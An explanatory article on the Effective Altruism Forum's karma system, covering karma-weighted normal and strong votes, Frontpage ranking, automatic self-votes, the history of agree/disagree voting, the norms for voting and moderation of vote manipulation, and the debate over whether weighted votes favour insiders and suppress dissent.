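# Karma, strong votes and agree/disagree voting on the Effective Altruism Forum

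## How votes are weighted and what a score decides

The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) is a website for posts and threaded comments about effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Ryan Carey set it up, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central organisations, has run it since 2017. Readers vote posts and comments up or down. The sum of those votes, called karma, determines how prominently a post or comment appears, and votes from users whose writing has earned more karma count for more. Critics say that this gives insiders too much power over what everyone else reads and rewards the wrong posts. Most of the voting system comes from LessWrong, an older forum about rationality that shares some of the EA Forum's readers.

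### The move to LessWrong's system

Until 2018, the EA Forum counted each vote as one point and listed the newest posts first. The hosting company planned to stop maintaining the forum's software at the end of that year. CEA considered off-the-shelf packages and building its own site, but chose the code that the LessWrong team had written in 2017 to replace that team's ageing forum.

Weighted votes came with that code. CEA told users that people with more karma would get "a slightly higher weight", because it thought established contributors judge content better than new users do. It also carried over everyone's existing karma, so people who had earned karma when all votes counted equally started with heavier votes.

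A commenter under CEA's announcement pointed out how many design choices were already built into the software: karma is a sum rather than an average, it does not decay with time, everything adds to one number, that number is displayed, and vote weight grows logarithmically. All of this is still true of the Forum's karma, although since 2022 readers have been able to mark agreement with a comment separately.

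For years the Forum and LessWrong shared a codebase, which is documented in LessWrong's *Forum Magnum*. CEA is now moving the Forum to a new codebase, rewriting it page by page, as Etherington explained in *EA Forum update migrating to a new codebase* (2026). It began with the home page and the post page, which with a few minor pages make up a little over 80% of traffic. It expects the rest to take 12 to 18 months. Etherington announced no change to karma or vote weights.

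### The weights

A normal vote takes one click. A strong vote takes a click-and-hold, or a double tap on a phone. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page lists how much each counts. The last column below, calculated from that page's thresholds, shows the karma needed for each level divided by the karma needed for the previous one.

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote | Multiple of previous threshold |
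|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | – |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 | 1.75 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 | 1.4 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 | 2 |

CEA's 2018 list had one more level, which gave users with at least 25,000 karma a normal vote worth 3 points. Nobody on the Forum had that much karma at the time. LessWrong dropped the level in February 2020, and the EA Forum's table no longer includes it.

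Between 100 and 50,000 karma the thresholds roughly double each time, so a user who doubles their karma gains about one point on a strong vote. A formula fits this stretch closely:

strong vote ≈ 3 × (log₁₀ karma − 1)

The formula gives 3 points at 100 karma, 6 at 1,000 and 9 at 10,000, as in the table, or three more points for every tenfold increase. Above 50,000 karma, the steps get closer together, so the formula gives slightly too few points. LessWrong's developers tried a coarser logarithm, found that it had too few gradations, and then picked values that felt right.

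Vote weight rises quickly with the first points of karma and more slowly after that. A newcomer's strong vote doubles at 10 karma, which one well-received comment can bring. The threshold at 1,000 karma is the only one that raises both kinds of vote, taking the normal vote from 1 to 2 and the strong vote from 5 to 6. The strong vote of someone with 10,000 karma is only one and a half times as heavy as that of someone with 1,000, and their normal votes carry the same weight.

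Many of the upper levels in the table have never applied to anyone on the EA Forum. In 2018 no user was above the 8-point level. Around 2022 a commenter under *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* posted the ranking of users by karma. Aaron Gertler led with 16,729, followed by Linch with 14,385, Peter Wildeford with 11,209 and MichaelA with 10,836. Those four could cast a 9-point vote, and everyone else was at 8 or below. In April 2025 a commenter called Jason said his own strong vote was worth 9 points, in the thread under Howard's *Poll* (2025), which asked whether people with more karma should have more powerful votes. Any user who has passed 25,000 karma by now can cast a 10-point vote.

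Even on LessWrong, which uses the same table in its *Vote Strength*, no user had reached the table's top level in mid-2026. The top account on its list of users, Eliezer Yudkowsky's, had 163,110 karma, which gives a 13-point strong vote. The 16-to-1 ratio that people sometimes quote is therefore only the table's maximum. On the EA Forum, the documented gap between the most established user and a brand-new one is 9 to 1 for strong votes and 2 to 1 for normal votes.

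### What a score controls

Karma most visibly affects a post's position on the Frontpage, the Forum's default list of posts. CEA replaced the old newest-first order with a slightly modified version of the ranking algorithm used by Hacker News, a technology news site. Rankings of this type divide a post's points by some power of its age, so every post sinks over time, but a high score slows its fall. If, for illustration, the site divided karma by age in hours, a post with 60 karma after 30 hours would tie with a post that had 20 karma after 10.

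CEA has experimented with how fast the list turns over. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, Cheng (2026), the former head of the team that runs the site, mentions varying the algorithm's "speed" according to how often a user visits. This had seemed sure to raise engagement, and Cheng was surprised by how little effect it had.

Readers can also use karma to adjust the order in which they see posts. If a reader sets a topic to −40, posts on that topic are ranked as though they had 40 fewer points. Readers who follow the Forum through a feed reader can limit the feed to posts above a chosen score, such as 30. By default, the Forum lists posts about the movement itself in a separate section below the main one.

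A low score makes posts and comments less visible. A post whose total falls below zero drops off the Frontpage, and a comment collapses if its total is negative enough, so readers have to click to open it. In Howard's thread, Jason recalled that −6 was low enough to hide a comment. By default, new comments with negative karma also drop out of the home page's list of recent discussion. Nothing is deleted, and a reader with the link can still open the post, but the practical effect is considerable because most people start from the home page.

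Users also vote on how relevant a topic label is to a post. These votes change the order of posts on the topic's page, and enough downvotes remove the label from the post. According to the Forum's guide, removal may take a strong downvote.

A user's own karma unlocks a few features, though nobody needs karma to post, comment or vote. Users need 100 karma to add a co-author without help from the staff. This rule was already in an older guide, *How to use the Forum* (Wise and Gertler, 2018), and the Forum's team says it is meant to make spam accounts less useful. Copying a post to LessWrong automatically requires 100 karma on LessWrong. In a 2019 comment on that guide, the developer JP Addison wrote that high-karma users can also moderate the discussion under their own posts, a feature the Forum took from LessWrong.

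Finally, a score affects how much its author's future votes weigh, because other people's votes on a piece count toward its author's karma, which sets the author's place in the table. When a post has several authors, each of them receives the karma. Karma never decays, so somebody who wrote a great deal in 2019 and little since still votes at full strength. A user can also reach a substantial vote weight with few posts. One user reported in *Revisiting the karma system* having a 5-point strong vote, and being very close to 6, after fewer than a dozen top-level posts. By the table, being that close to 6 means having almost 1,000 karma.

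### The author's own vote

The software automatically casts a strong upvote from the author on each new post, so a first-time author's post starts at 1 point and a post by someone with 10,000 karma starts at 9. When a post has two authors, the software casts two such votes. One pair of authors found that their joint post had started at 8 or 9 points and ranked far above other posts of the same age.

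Comments seem to start with a weaker self-vote than posts. LessWrong at first gave comments a strong self-vote too, and its users complained that a typical comment's score then reflected who wrote it more than what anyone thought of it. On the EA Forum, Jason's reply in Howard's thread stood at +4 although his strong vote is worth 9, which suggests that comments now start with a normal vote, worth 1 or 2.

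The self-vote raises the score of the piece but adds nothing to the author's karma. Authors can withdraw it, but few have a reason to. Michael Dickens, who dislikes strong votes and otherwise never uses them, told Howard that he leaves the automatic ones on his posts because removing them would penalise his writing relative to everyone else's. An author whose karma has grown can also cancel the self-vote on an old piece and cast it again at the new weight.

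An eight-point head start matters little for a post that ends up with 150 points. It matters more in the first hours, when few people have voted and the post's age has not yet lowered its ranking. If a newcomer and a user with 10,000 karma post at the same moment, their posts start at 1 and 9 points. One normal downvote from a reader with 1,000 karma takes the newcomer's post to −1, below the Frontpage threshold. The other post would need five such downvotes to fall below it. Posts with more points also stay visible for longer, so the post that started at 9 has more time to collect votes.

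The same arithmetic applies to strong votes on comments. If a newcomer's comment starts at 1, one strong downvote from a user with 2,500 karma lowers it to −6, the score that Jason remembered as enough to hide it.

### Reading a total

The Forum shows the net total next to each post and comment. Hovering over that number with a mouse also shows how many people voted. Hovering works badly on phones, and some phone users have failed to find the voter count.

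The same karma and vote count can result from very different votes. The natural reading of 5 karma from 5 votes is five upvotes worth 1 each, which is one of several possibilities. The post could also have upvotes worth 4 and 6 and downvotes worth 1, 1 and 3, or one upvote worth 9 and four downvotes worth 1 each. In that last case, four of the five voters disliked the post, and if the upvote worth 9 is the author's automatic vote, every reader who voted disliked it.

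Two inferences are safe, because every vote moves the total by at least one point and no normal vote moves it by more than two:

- If the total is smaller than the number of votes, at least one person voted down.
- If the total is more than twice the number of votes, at least one person cast a strong upvote.

A post with 40 karma from 12 votes therefore has at least one strong upvote, quite possibly the author's. A comment with 3 karma from 8 votes has at least one downvote. When the total lies between the two limits, as with 5 karma from 5 votes or 9 from 6, the voters may have broadly and mildly approved, or they may have disagreed with each other.

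Negative totals are just as ambiguous. Jason gave Howard the example of a piece that nine readers upvote with normal votes worth 2 points each, while three readers strong-downvote it with votes worth 9, 8 and 7. The total is 18 minus 24, or −6. Someone who hovers over the score sees −6 from 12 votes and would probably not guess that three quarters of the voters upvoted the piece.

The Forum's database stores the split between upvotes and downvotes, and users have asked to see it. When one user proposed adding it to the hover text, a member of the Forum's team doubted that it was worth the clutter and said it would make votes slightly less anonymous. Heavy votes are already a little less anonymous, because a jump of 9 in a quiet thread suggests a vote by one of the users who can cast a 9, and the ranking from around 2022 had only four of them.

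## Choosing between normal, strong and agree/disagree votes

A karma total doesn't show why people voted as they did, but readers can guess more easily if voters use the buttons for similar reasons. The Forum's guide to norms, which Lizka Vaintrob began and other members of the team have since revised, suggests what those reasons should be. The table below follows the guide, with a few entries from a fuller version that Will Aldred, one of the moderators, posted in June 2025 in *Will Aldred's Quick takes* (2022 onwards).

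| Vote | Good reasons | Poor reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Strong upvote | It will help people do good; you learned something important; many more people might benefit from seeing it | You agree and want others to see this opinion first |
| Upvote | It adds to the conversation or was useful to you; others should imitate something about it; you just like it | You like the author |
| Downvote | It contains a relevant error; it adds nothing, or distracts | It has grammatical mistakes |
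| Strong downvote | It has many factual errors and bad reasoning; it is manipulative or seriously breaks the norms; it is spam | You disagree with the opinion |

A well-argued case for a view therefore doesn't deserve a strong downvote, however firmly you reject the view. Normal and strong downvotes differ mostly in degree. When a user asked what a "relevant error" was, Aldred said it meant a factual error or mistaken reasoning. A comment or post with a lot of either earns a strong downvote.

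The guide is looser about normal votes, for which liking a comment is reason enough to upvote it. People tend to like comments they agree with, so karma partly reflects agreement even when everyone follows the guide.

Lizka's guide also asks people to judge each piece on its own merits and not defer to others' opinions. Explaining a downvote in a comment is optional but can help, because many users find downvotes confusing or upsetting. In 2023, a newcomer called Denis said he had received a few downvotes without comments and, though he wanted the feedback, had no idea what to change.

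### Whether voters know the guidance

All of this is advice, and users can vote by whatever criteria they prefer as long as they avoid a few forbidden practices. Aldred thought that "guidelines" would be a better word than "suggestions", and worried that many voters had never seen them, which are deep inside a long page. Someone can also vote badly for years without getting any feedback, whereas a bad comment soon gets downvotes and replies.

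On 10 June 2025 he ran a poll, hoping especially to reach people who vote but rarely write. It asked how familiar users had been with the voting guidelines before reading his post, not whether they followed them. Two replies showed that the answers would mean little. Isaac Dunn had been unsure whether he knew the guidelines, found that they matched his guess, and counted himself as familiar with them. Michael Dickens had the same thought but voted at the opposite end of the scale.

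Aldred conceded that his poll combined three questions, namely whether people vote in line with the guidelines, whether they have read them, and how well they remember them. He let it run because many people had already voted, and said the moderators would have to untangle the results. He reported no result in the thread, so there is still no figure for how many voters follow the guidelines.

One idea from the replies was to show a short version of the guidelines when a user hovers over the voting buttons. Aldred liked the idea and wanted the reminders to appear often at first, then gradually less, but he wasn't sure the rest of the team agreed.

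*EA Forum update (June 2025)* (Cheng, 2025) reports that the team changed the prompt next to the karma buttons from "How much do you like this overall?" to "Is this a valuable contribution?" Users had complained about the old wording two years earlier. The new question is closer to the guidance, since when you think a comment is wrong, it is easier to call it valuable than to say you like it.

### Where the agreement vote came from

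The other way to keep agreement out of karma is to give it its own button. Someone proposed "side votes" in the comments on CEA's 2018 announcement of the new Forum, but LessWrong built the feature first.

LessWrong's team first tested agreement voting on a single post, with its author's consent. Readers could vote on their overall feeling about a comment and, separately, on whether they agreed with it. The team picked this post because heated threads like it tended to go badly under the ordinary system. One reader objected that a post discussing the suicides and psychosis of named people was the wrong place to test a voting widget. The team went on to try the feature on more than 15 threads and enabled it for all new comment threads in June 2022.

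In *"Two-factor" voting ("two dimensional": karma, agreement) for EA forum?*, posted on 25 June, David Reinstein (2022) asked for the Forum to copy it. He wanted to keep agreement with a claim separate from appreciation of the contribution. One commenter was tired of losing karma for supplying useful information in support of an unpopular argument. Reinstein also passed on two criticisms from LessWrong, that the display was confusing and that it was often hard to say what "agree" referred to. He suggested letting authors state the claim they wanted people to vote on.

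CEA first asked authors to opt in to a trial on their own posts. This went very slowly, and in September 2022 CEA turned the feature on for all new comment threads. The original rules were these:

- Agreement votes applied to comments and not to posts.
- They changed neither the comment's karma nor its author's, and had no effect on sorting or visibility.
- Users could agree or disagree normally or strongly, and a strong vote weighed more if the voter had more karma.

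The last rule produced some strange scores. On LessWrong, which had the same rule, one user saw a single vote take a comment's agreement score to −10 and asked what that was supposed to mean.

CEA expected to keep the feature but said it would review it in October. The next update, *Search, subforums, and other Forum updates (October 2022)* (2022), covers the new search page, two pilot subforums and a faster site, but not agreement votes. No later title in the team's list of announcements, *Forum updates and new features*, refers to a review of them. The October update reports record numbers of votes and voters in September. This is poor evidence for the new buttons, because every other measure of activity also set a record, and the Forum had its busiest day up to then on the final day of an essay contest.

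### What the agreement number counts now

The rules changed in 2023, when CEA wanted to add emoji reactions. Some authors had told the team that after many hours of work on a post, the only positive feedback they got was karma, which could feel "opaque and sterile". But most users who tried an early version found it confusing to have karma, agreement and reactions on the same comment. In *Feedback requested*, Phadke, Hasselblad and Clifford (2023) therefore proposed simplifying agreement voting by removing strong votes and perhaps showing who had voted.

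Jason objected to the loss of anonymity. He recalled that some people feared professional consequences for what they said on the Forum. If they could not disagree anonymously, he argued, the vote totals would not accurately reflect how much support a comment had.

In July 2023, CEA launched a version that made agree and disagree two of the reactions. They stayed anonymous, while the other reactions show who left them. CEA also removed strong agreement and disagreement. It had planned to offer only positive reactions apart from "disagree", because authors in its tests felt obliged to answer a "confused" face but couldn't tell what had confused the reader.

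On newer threads, the agreement figure is best read as a count of people. CEA did not say explicitly whether an agreement from somebody with over 1,000 karma still counts double, as their normal upvote does. But a reaction is normally one mark per person, and nobody can now move the figure by 9. CEA introduced the merged system only on new posts, so threads from between September 2022 and July 2023 may still show weighted totals. Some of the Forum's help text also still describes strong agreement votes as if they existed.

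The merger also caused the software to count a reaction as a vote, even if the person had not upvoted or downvoted. A comment with one upvote and two reactions showed 1 karma from 3 votes, so its author could easily conclude, wrongly, that someone had downvoted it. Cheng's June 2025 update removed reactions from the vote count.

Phadke left posts out of agree/disagree voting because a post often makes many points, so it is hard to agree or disagree with the whole. Isaac Dunn replied that people do disagree with whole posts, and downvote them. He added that many posts give several arguments for one conclusion, which readers can accept or reject, and that anyone who finds a post too mixed to judge can skip the agreement vote. Jeroen Willems said he would rather have agreement votes on posts than any of the proposed reactions.

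A reader who disagrees with a post's conclusion but has no button for saying so is likely to downvote the post. The agreement vote was meant to prevent this on comments.

After the 2023 launch, the team said it was keen to try agreement votes on posts, but neither Cheng's update nor Etherington's account of the new codebase announces them. Since 2025, authors have been able to add a poll to a post, comment or quick take (a short informal post). Readers place themselves on a scale in response to a statement the author has written, which is close to what Reinstein had asked for.

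### One comment, four votes

Suppose a post estimates how many lives a charity saves by giving out mosquito nets, and somebody comments: "This estimate is twice what it should be, because half the nets never get hung up. Anyone who had bothered to read the surveys would know that." The comment contains a useful consideration, a factual claim and a sneer, so four reasonable readers could each vote on it differently.

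| Karma | Agreement | What the reader thinks |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Agree | Half the nets do go unused, and donors need to know it |
| Up | Disagree | Unused nets are worth raising, but the surveys put the share far below half |
| Down | Agree | The correction is right, but the sneer makes the discussion worse |
| Down | Disagree | The figure is wrong and the tone is bad |

If each karma vote is worth 1 point, the four votes leave the comment's karma unchanged, with two people agreeing and two disagreeing. If the third reader has 1,000 karma and votes strongly, that vote takes away 6 points instead of 1, and the comment may collapse even though that reader thinks it is correct. Agreement votes don't affect whether the comment collapses.

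Agreeing with a comment while downvoting it is the rarest combination. During LessWrong's first trial, a user who expected few natural examples posted "Yudkowsky is so awesome!!" to create one. Another user replied that the comment was valuable as a demonstration and so shouldn't be downvoted, but without downvotes it would no longer demonstrate the combination.

### Whether the two votes differ in practice

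Guy Raveh, a Forum user, doubted from the start that people needed both karma and agree/disagree votes. He couldn't imagine strongly disagreeing with a comment and wanting more people to see it, or agreeing with one and wanting fewer to. He downvotes comments that he thinks promote bad ideas, and strongly downvotes dangerous ones, so "in the vast majority of cases" his two votes would match.

One reader answered by upvoting Raveh's comment and disagreeing with it, since it made a sensible, good-faith argument for a position the reader didn't hold. Raveh enjoyed the irony but kept his view. Another user told him he could cast matching votes, but said that strongly downvoting an idea for being dangerous seemed dishonest unless the comment revealed hazardous technical information. Raveh's example of a dangerous idea was a comment saying that the public doesn't know what is good for it and that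 altruists should find a way to avoid answering to politicians. Under the guidance, disliking that opinion is a reason for a disagree vote but not for a strong downvote.

Someone else asked for a real comment that had changed a reader's beliefs even though the reader disagreed with it. The person who answered named two comments they had found very helpful, one by Matthew Barnett that they mildly disagreed with and one by Paul Christiano that they strongly disagreed with.

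Raveh is probably right about most votes. When agreement voting launched on LessWrong, a user there predicted that karma would follow agreement in most cases and offered to bet on it. The user expected the exceptions to be excellent arguments for unpopular views, banal truths and posts about social conflicts. A Forum user later called the correlation "incredibly high" but gave no number. But a single score does the most damage when people vote on excellent arguments for unpopular views or posts about social conflicts, so the second vote can be worth having even if it is redundant nine times out of ten. One user wanted to search for comments with high karma and high disagreement, reasoning that people must have upvoted them for something other than agreement.

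Some LessWrong users, however, disliked having to make two judgements about every comment. One of them, Duncan, said he could get no meaning from the scores on one of his comments, which stood at +8 karma and −9 agreement. The disagreement discouraged him more than downvotes did, because it felt like being told he was unlike everybody else. Another user was happy to see disagreement with a comment that people had also upvoted.

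Agreement scores are easy to overinterpret when few people have voted. Two disagree votes and no agree votes can look like a consensus against a comment, even though only two readers voted and hundreds may have seen it without voting. Under Reinstein's post, a user who liked the idea of showing agreement as a percentage pointed out that 75% of four votes means something different from 75% of forty. Long comments are also hard to vote on, because a reader may agree with one claim and disagree with the next. One user suggested splitting them into several short comments so that people could vote on each separately, though he admitted that this would look strange on the Forum as it is.

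### Forbidden votes and how moderators find them

According to the guide, the moderators "will almost certainly ban" people who use several accounts to vote on the same post or comment. The same applies to mass voting, which means voting on many of a user's posts and comments simply because that user wrote them. Second accounts and pseudonyms are allowed.

Users should avoid asking friends or colleagues for votes, though Lizka's guide does not attach the same threat to this. It is fine to post a link to your organisation's work in a public channel and say that you like it, but it is bad to tell everyone to upvote it and worse to ask people to downvote criticism of your work.

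Votes are private by default, even from administrators. Moderators can find out how a user has voted, who voted on a post and which IP address a comment came from. The guide allows this only for suspected mass downvoting or abuse of multiple accounts, attempts to get around a ban, and severe safety concerns.

Moderators cannot look any of this up themselves. An engineer has to query the database, and usually shows them anonymised data first. If the pattern looks bad enough, a smaller group of moderators sees the names and decides whether to contact, warn or ban anyone. One moderator estimated that such checks happen no more than once or twice a month on average. The team deliberately keeps its criteria for suspicion vague because a precise description would help people evade them.

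Some of the detection is automatic. A user commenting on Lizka's guide had received a private warning after the system notified the team that he was voting on another user's comments unusually often. He thought it might be a false alarm, because he had been reading certain people's comments to understand their thinking and had judged each one separately. Frequency alone doesn't show whether someone is doing that or acting on a grudge, so somebody has to look at the votes.

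In one case the moderators indefinitely banned eight accounts belonging to one person, who had used them to downvote posts and comments from the organisation Nonlinear and upvote criticism of it. Weighting votes by karma limits the effect of such a scheme, because eight accounts with no karma can move a score by only 8 points in total, as much as one strong vote from a user with 5,000 karma. A count of agreement isn't weighted this way, so the same eight accounts would look like eight people.

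The moderators have also suspended and publicly named users who upvoted their own comments from second accounts. Some users thought being named was a much heavier penalty than the suspension. One argued that a private warning would stop nearly everybody, and that moderators pursue self-voting mainly because it is easy to catch, even though downvoting out of disagreement does more harm to discussion. Others replied that naming people lets users check whether the moderators are consistent, and that more people would try self-voting if the first offence carried no penalty.

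One user argued for treating the two differently because the intent differs. Someone who votes from a second account is deliberately deceiving readers for personal benefit, whereas someone who downvotes an opinion they dislike may only be giving in to an ordinary bias. The user suggested permanently removing an offender's right to vote or to hold extra accounts, which they thought would fit the offence better than publicity. For the ordinary bias, the critic of public naming proposed sending users private reports on their own voting habits, such as how often their karma and agreement votes coincide and whether they keep voting for or against the same people.

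## Judging whether weighted votes favour insiders and suppress dissent

An older argument is about how much each vote should count. When CEA announced the new Forum in 2018, it defended giving established contributors heavier votes as the best way to maintain "particularly high standards of discussion". It admitted that karma would become more "elitist" and said it didn't want a "tyranny of a few users". It was somewhat reassured that the users with the most karma at the time held very different views.

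A commenter replied that this might not last. If supporters of three viewpoints start with 50%, 30% and 20% of the voting power, and people upvote what they agree with, the largest group earns karma fastest and its votes become heavier, so the smallest group's share shrinks. The commenter also asked what a maximum of 16 points would achieve that a maximum of 2 or 4 wouldn't.

On the first question, CEA said any feedback would be minor because each extra point of vote weight is much harder to earn than the last. Users with about 5,000 karma, the most anyone had then, would need 30 to 50 times as much activity to reach the top of the table. CEA called the extra weight "a fairly light thumb on the scale" and said a few newer users who disagreed could easily outweigh it. It didn't answer the second question directly.

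CEA is right that the feedback isn't runaway. Knight Lee, a commenter in Howard's 2025 thread, imagined a camp of 67 people and a camp of 33, each upvoting only its own side. If vote weight were proportional to karma, the larger camp's lead would keep doubling. The Forum's table is much flatter, so the larger camp's advantage levels off, though it doesn't disappear. Suppose each member of the smaller camp has 500 karma and each member of the larger camp has 1,000, and all cast strong votes, worth 5 and 6 points respectively. A comment from the larger camp then gets 402 points and one from the smaller camp gets 165, so weighting increases the lead from 2 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1. To gain a second extra point per vote, members of the larger camp would each need 2,500 karma, five times as much as each member of the smaller camp has.

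### What CEA's average leaves out

CEA also estimated what the average strong vote would be worth, assuming that each level of the table has half as many users as the level below. Half of all users would have a 1-point strong vote, a quarter a 2-point vote, and so on, for an average of 2 points. If users are active in proportion to the weight of their strong vote, so that someone with a 16-point vote is 16 times as active as a newcomer, the average is about 3.

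Both averages are correct, but they don't show who controls the points. CEA did not calculate the shares below, but they follow from its second set of assumptions if every vote is a strong vote.

| Strong vote worth | Share of users | Share of votes | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 50% | 25% | 8% |
| 2 to 4 points | 44% | 56% | 52% |
| 5 points or more | 6% | 19% | 40% |

The top group is 6.25% of users before rounding. It casts about 19% of the votes and controls about 40% of the points, although the average vote is worth only 3 points. Influence can therefore be quite concentrated even when the average vote is worth little. Because these users vote more often than others, they would still have about 19% of the points if all votes counted equally, so weighting roughly doubles their share.

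Normal votes are less unequal. If everyone cast only normal votes, the same group would control about 27% of the points, so its actual share depends on how many of the Forum's votes are strong. Jason asked for that number in the comments on *Possible changes to EA, a big upvoted list* (Young, 2023) but didn't get it. CEA also made the simplifying assumption that each level has half as many users as the one below, rather than counting them.

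### Whether karma identifies good judges

In May 2022, a user called Arepo reopened the argument in *Revisiting the karma system*. Arepo thought that CEA's reply had become less convincing because many users now had heavy votes. Comments also get far fewer votes than posts, so one or two strong votes stand out more. Users with the most karma tend to be the most active, so they are probably also the most committed to the movement and the most likely to share its usual beliefs. Those beliefs would get extra attention anyway, and heavier votes add to it. Upvotes on this complaint took Arepo past 1,000 karma, which increased the weight of Arepo's votes.

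Stefan Schubert wanted larger differences in vote weight because he found the best-informed users' views much more informative. He guessed that people with heavy votes mostly avoid voting on topics they don't understand. Arepo replied that nobody would go to a Fields Medallist to learn improvised comedy, and that the Forum covers subjects just as far apart. Guy Raveh thought a long history of activity might show that someone knows what other Forum users think, but not that they are well informed about reality.

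In another thread, a defender of weighting made a more modest version of Schubert's argument, that somebody who earned 5,000 karma by writing about global health is probably still better at spotting good work on extinction risks than the average user with 100 karma. This seems plausible and would justify some weighting, but it doesn't establish how much.

Karma also rewards quantity, as Schubert conceded. A heavy vote is therefore good evidence that a user has spent a lot of time on the Forum, but weaker evidence that they judge posts well. Michael St Jules, who had written the fifth most comments on the Forum, attributed his high ranking mainly to the large number of his comments that had each received one or two normal upvotes. Another user objected to having about 3.5 times Jobst Heitzig's vote weight merely because Heitzig was too busy with an academic career to write much on the Forum.

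### How a few voters can hide a comment

Jason gives an example in Howard's thread of how a minority can hide a comment. Three strong downvotes outweigh nine normal upvotes, leaving the comment at −6. If all twelve votes counted equally, it would be at 6. The majority could respond with strong votes of their own, but they can't see that they are the majority.

In Jason's second example, five people strong-downvote a comment and four strong-upvote it, and each strong vote is worth 6 points. The total is again −6, so strong voting hides the comment on a 5–4 split even though all nine voters have equal weight. If they had all cast normal votes worth 1 point, the total would be −1.

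Jason worried more about how often people cast strong votes than about how much karma they have. A user with 100 karma who strong-votes much more often than he does can move scores more. People seem to have very different standards for strong votes. In Young's thread, one user had never noticed the guidance on them and cast them whenever he felt "somewhat strongly". Another used them to offset the votes of people whose karma and agreement votes always match. Linch, one of the users with the most karma, hardly ever cast any beyond the automatic ones on new posts.

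*Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* compares strong voting to a party where the most forceful speakers dominate. Its author had noticed that she expressed her opinions more tentatively than many of her male friends, even when she was equally sure of them, and she suspected that strong votes similarly favour people who are readier to push their views. Nobody has tested this, but the possibility is a reason to treat how often people use strong votes as a separate problem from how much those votes count.

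St Jules complained that one established user could push a new post off the Frontpage with a strong downvote, which he called "unilateral and anonymous censorship power". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that this is rarely a problem because enough people read the page that lists all posts. He had found in LessWrong's traffic data that posts with negative karma tended to get slightly more attention than posts with low positive karma.

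This evidence is better than most in the debate, but it comes from another site. St Jules was fairly active on the EA Forum and hadn't known that the page existed, and Arepo rarely looked beyond the Frontpage. St Jules added that a strong downvote may leave a post with a low but positive score, and that such a post wouldn't get the extra attention Habryka had seen for posts with negative scores. Habryka's data also don't cover collapsed comments.

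### Retaliation, departures and the 2025 poll

Howard ran his poll during the EA Forum's *DIY Debate Week* (2025), an event for trying out the new poll feature. He was concerned that people with the dominant views earn more karma, gain heavier votes and use them to upvote posts they agree with, while downvotes discourage dissenters from writing.

Bob Jacobs, a longtime critic of the system, said that this had happened to him. After he argued against "HBD" ("human biodiversity", a label for claims that races differ innately in traits such as intelligence), people downvoted his older writing and he lost vote weight. He pointed out that votes on the Forum help determine who gets voting power as well as how comments are rated, which gives people a reason to upvote their allies and downvote their opponents everywhere.

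How much vote weight someone loses this way depends on how close their karma is to a threshold. Ten strong downvotes worth 6 points each reduce an author's karma by 60. An author with 1,040 karma would fall below 1,000, which would halve their normal vote and reduce their strong vote from 6 points to 5. An author with 2,000 karma would lose no vote weight.

Another user told Jacobs to take his case to the moderators, who ban mass downvoting. Jacobs answered that he had raised the matter publicly with a member of CEA's staff and received downvotes for it. He also thought that moderators would never notice people who downvoted an opponent only occasionally. Readers can't tell from his account who voted or why, but moderators could check it against the database.

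Jacobs, who had largely left the Forum, warned that people who dislike the karma system tend to leave, so the views of those who remain overstate satisfaction with it. Howard's poll has the same problem. More than 60 people took part, but Howard did not report how many took each side. Of twelve commenters whose exact positions are known, nine leaned towards giving people with more karma heavier votes and three leaned against. This suggests some support among active users, but twelve people who chose to comment are not a representative sample of the Forum's readers, let alone of the people who have left.

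### Whether dissent still gets through

Toby Tremlett of the Forum's team replied to Howard that weighted voting helps make moderation sustainable. When he saw posts with negative scores, he usually agreed with the score. When he saw a good post that others had strong-downvoted, he strong-upvoted it. He could imagine the system failing if users with high karma represented an old orthodoxy that new users wanted to move past, but he didn't see this happening.

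The user titotal doubted that moderation needed weighted votes, since volunteers moderate the Reddit community for the spreadsheet program Excel, which is about three times as active as the Forum. Jason replied that the Forum also has to cope with sudden controversies, such as the one over FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism. But he asked whether there was any evidence that heavily weighted votes gave better results than lightly weighted ones, and nobody offered any. Tremlett's agreement with the scores doesn't settle the question, because critics suspect that established users share blind spots.

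Abraham Rowe, who had sometimes posted unpopular things, thought well-argued posts still got plenty of upvotes from people who disagreed with them. Weighted voting had existed for years, and he would have expected more evidence of entrenchment by then. Neel Nanda said that equal votes could help only if there were valuable posts with low karma that would have scored well under equal voting. He guessed any penalty for dissent was fairly small.

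Nanda's condition is the right one to test, and critics have found only isolated cases that might meet it. Nick Laing linked to a comment in an animal-welfare thread that he considered fairly reasonable but that would have had negative karma without his strong upvote. St Jules recalled that users with substantial karma had strong-downvoted several of his comments on ethical views that give priority to reducing suffering, but he knew of no posts that had been treated this way. One defender, commenting on *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, wanted experienced users to be able to rescue good posts that look dull to newcomers, which is roughly what Laing had done for the comment. Two others said they used strong downvotes mainly or only to hide spam.

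Voters can seem more hostile to a post than they are. A commenter thought that Arepo's post had received "a fair number of downvotes", and St Jules had watched its score fall from over 20 to somewhere between 11 and 16. Charles He, a user who had been collecting voting data, looked up the votes and found eight strong upvotes, seven normal upvotes, one strong downvote and one normal downvote. Most voters had upvoted the post, and the single strong downvote could explain most of the drop. The post eventually reached 61 karma, so voting did not suppress this criticism of the system.

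Charles He also asked Arepo for examples of groupthink. One that Arepo gave involved the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an intelligent system could have almost any goal. Arepo thought many effective altruists wrongly took this thesis to show that AI was extremely likely to wipe out humanity. Even if Arepo was right, there was no evidence linking the mistake to vote weights.

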